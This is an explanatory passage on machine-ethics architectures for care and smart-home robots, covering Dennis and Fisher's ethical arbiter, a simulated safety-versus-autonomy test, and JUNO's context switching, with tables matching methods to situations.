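If no single source covers every harm, a designer can combine several. Dennis and Fisher propose a separate predictor, called an evidential reasoner, for each ethical concern. The predictors assess the available options and pass their findings to a single decision component, the ethical arbiter, which ranks the options.

Suppose a robot hears a thud from the bathroom. It can go in, ask through the door or call a nurse. A simulator estimates how soon each option would get help to the man inside, and a record of his wishes shows that he has told the robot never to enter. Dennis and Fisher's diagram also includes a politeness reasoner, which might object to going in without knocking. The arbiter could put a possible serious injury first, his wishes second and politeness last. The robot would then ask through the door if doing so delayed help by only a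 few seconds and the designer chose to ignore such a short delay.

This design lets engineers verify the arbiter's ranking without proving that every forecast is accurate, and each predictor can work at the speed its subject requires. Some concerns need no simulation. Arkin's group adapted its ethical governor for conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so can't show what they feel. The system looks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and uses rules to decide whether to speak or gesture. It has more time to reason than a robot that must prevent an accident.

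Programmers have since tried the full design in simulation. In one test, a robot accompanied a person across a grid in which some squares were radioactive. One predictor recommended actions for her safety and another for her autonomy, and the arbiter multiplied their scores by weights and chose the action with the highest result. She entered radioactive squares more often when autonomy had more weight. Increasing the weight on safety made the robot annoy her more but didn't reduce her exposure to radiation.

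The test shows that the parts can work together, but its measure of autonomy was very crude. The program treated the person as annoyed once the robot had stayed close to her for four steps in a row. A robot that kept its distance and overruled all her decisions would have passed. The weighted sum also means that safety and autonomy must again be compared on one scale, which is difficult, though the arbiter could use a strict order instead.

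Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the architecture separates the problems without solving any of them. They leave open whether predictors should report how certain and how severe a harm is, and whether predictors may suggest actions. Designers also need to decide what the arbiter does when a predictor returns no answer. If the arbiter treats a missing answer as no harm, the robot will be least cautious about the harms its predictors handle worst.

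### Switching the model when the context changes

The verified consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues built in 2015 rated an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. It also simulated one action at a time, so it could not detect when a harmless action would leave it with only bad options.

The switching that lets JUNO's smart home use different values at night can also change other parts of the model. In this scheme, which Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2021, each context has a guard formula (a logical condition) and a set of changes. JUNO repeats this cycle:

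1. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives and draws further conclusions from them.
2. It goes back to a default model and applies the changes for every context whose condition is true.
3. HERA determines which actions are permissible under the new model, and JUNO carries one out.

Because JUNO starts from the default each time, changes from an earlier context don't linger. In one of the paper's models, being able to see is worth +10 by default and using electricity −1. The day context adds the fact that people can see without the lights, and the night context lowers the value of seeing to 0. These totals follow from those values, leaving out effects that are the same in both columns:

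| Context | Lights off | Lights on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 | 9 | Off |
| Evening (default) | 0 | 9 | On |
| Night | 0 | −1 | Off |

The lights are off by day because the context changes what turning them on would achieve, and at night because it changes how much that result is worth. The mechanism can therefore adjust both the prediction and the ranking. It can also add goals and change whom an action helps or harms.

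Switching contexts makes a list more flexible but doesn't make it complete, because switching can't change the causal equations or the set of actions. For example, a context for fast walkers would help the robot in the corridor only if the equation for falling already included speed.

JUNO requires any two contexts that can be true at the same time to agree on every value they both set. Suppose a designer added a fire context in which being able to see is worth 10. During a fire at night, this would conflict with the night context, which sets that value to 0. The designer could limit the night context to nights without a fire, but writing such exceptions gets harder as the number of contexts grows. Dennis and colleagues leave real conflicts between contexts to future work.

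The proof that the home evacuates in a fire covers every combination and sequence of contexts, but it assumes the program believes there is a fire. JUNO treats anything missing from its beliefs as false, so if the smoke sensor fails, the program acts as if there were no fire.

Checking every context is worthwhile because a fault may appear in only one. The double-effect home would not evacuate because people needed the lights to see the way out. Nobody needs the lights by day, so a test at noon would have missed this fault. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking particular scenarios, such as a fire at any time of day.

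### Matching methods to situations

The table shows which method suits each kind of situation. "Argued" marks a recommendation supported by reasoning or worked examples but not tested in practice.

| Situation | Suitable method | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few options with stable effects, such as a fire at home | Listed consequences | A wrong causal link or value that looks harmless | Model checking of a simulated home |
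| People moving near physical hazards | Simulation | Wrong speeds, or people who react unexpectedly | Trials with small robots standing in for people |
| Familiar tasks with little time to decide | Stored associations | Something changes and the stored outcome is wrong | Argued by Vanderelst and Winfield; no direct comparison |
| Rare but grave physical harm | Simulation that deliberately includes dangerous cases | The designer misjudges how often those cases occur | Argued from probabilities |
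| Lies and manipulation | Listed consequences, perhaps with a model of beliefs | Nobody lists the harm, or its value is too low | Argued from worked examples |
| Privacy in a family; a person's right to decide | A record of what people have agreed to, and asking them | The record is out of date, or the person can't answer | Argued by Dennis and Fisher |
| Physical and personal harms at once | Several predictors and one decision component | A harm without a predictor counts as zero | Simulated grid with a crude measure of autonomy |
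| Values that depend on the time or activity | Listed consequences with context switching | A missed context, or two that conflict | Model checking of evacuation; conflicts unresolved |
| Harm that appears only after several actions | Planning with listed effects, for small problems | Too many sequences to check | Small worked examples |
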